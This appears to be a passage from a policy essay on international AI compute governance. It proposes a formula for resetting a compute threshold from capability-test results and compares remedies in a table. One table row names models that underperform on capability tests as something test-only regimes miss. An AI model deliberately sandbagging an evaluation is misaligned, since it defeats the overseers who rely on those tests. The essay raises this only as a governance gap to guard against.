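*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that tests can't cover every risk, so compute should remain the trigger and governments should use tests to decide where to set the threshold. An expert panel would revise the threshold regularly. The paper cites the European Commission's power to update the AI Act's threshold without a full parliamentary vote.

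A panel with members from rival states would need a formula, or it would argue about every revision. One option is:

T = C_min / g^w

C_min is the least compute used to train any model that has passed the agreed cyber test, g is the expected yearly fall in the compute needed, and w is the number of years the new threshold has to last. If the smallest successful model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the parties expect a tenfold yearly fall and review the threshold once a year, they would set it at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the compute needed fell fiftyfold a year instead, the threshold would be too high after seven months, and the next review could correct it. The error in a timetable based on the same forecast would grow every year.

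Evaluators could do much of this work on open-weight models, without either government's permission. Secret models would be missing from the data, so C_min might be too high. A heavily distilled or specialised model could also pass with very little training compute, which would lower the threshold to training runs too small for inspectors to monitor.

For a testing trigger, this seems the best option, with the yearly timetable as a fallback if the panel can't agree on C_min. A declaration duty could also use a relative threshold, since the duty is meant to reveal the scale of a rival's effort.

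| Remedy | What it covers | What it misses | What the parties must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the threshold | Dangerous models that need less compute each year, if the chosen rate is right | Runs on clusters too small to find; sudden jumps in efficiency | Training compute of each declared run |
| Threshold relative to the largest runs | The leaders' newest and largest models | Smaller models that catch up | The size of the largest runs, including secret ones |
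| Effective compute | Models made more capable by better methods | Gains that the agreed efficiency figure leaves out | Training recipes, if each developer has its own figure |
| Lower threshold for cyber training | Declared security training at known sites | Short runs elsewhere; security skill learned from ordinary code | Training data, code and automatic checks |
| Research controls | New methods used on large declared clusters | Small secret experiments; distillation; security training with approved methods | Research plans, code and access to researchers |
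| Capability tests alone | Any submitted model that shows the skill, whatever its size | Models that nobody submits or that underperform | The model itself, or supervised access to it |
| Compute threshold reset by tests | Models at or above the smallest size known to be dangerous, with a margin | Secret models; new methods that appear between reviews | Compute totals and pass-or-fail results |
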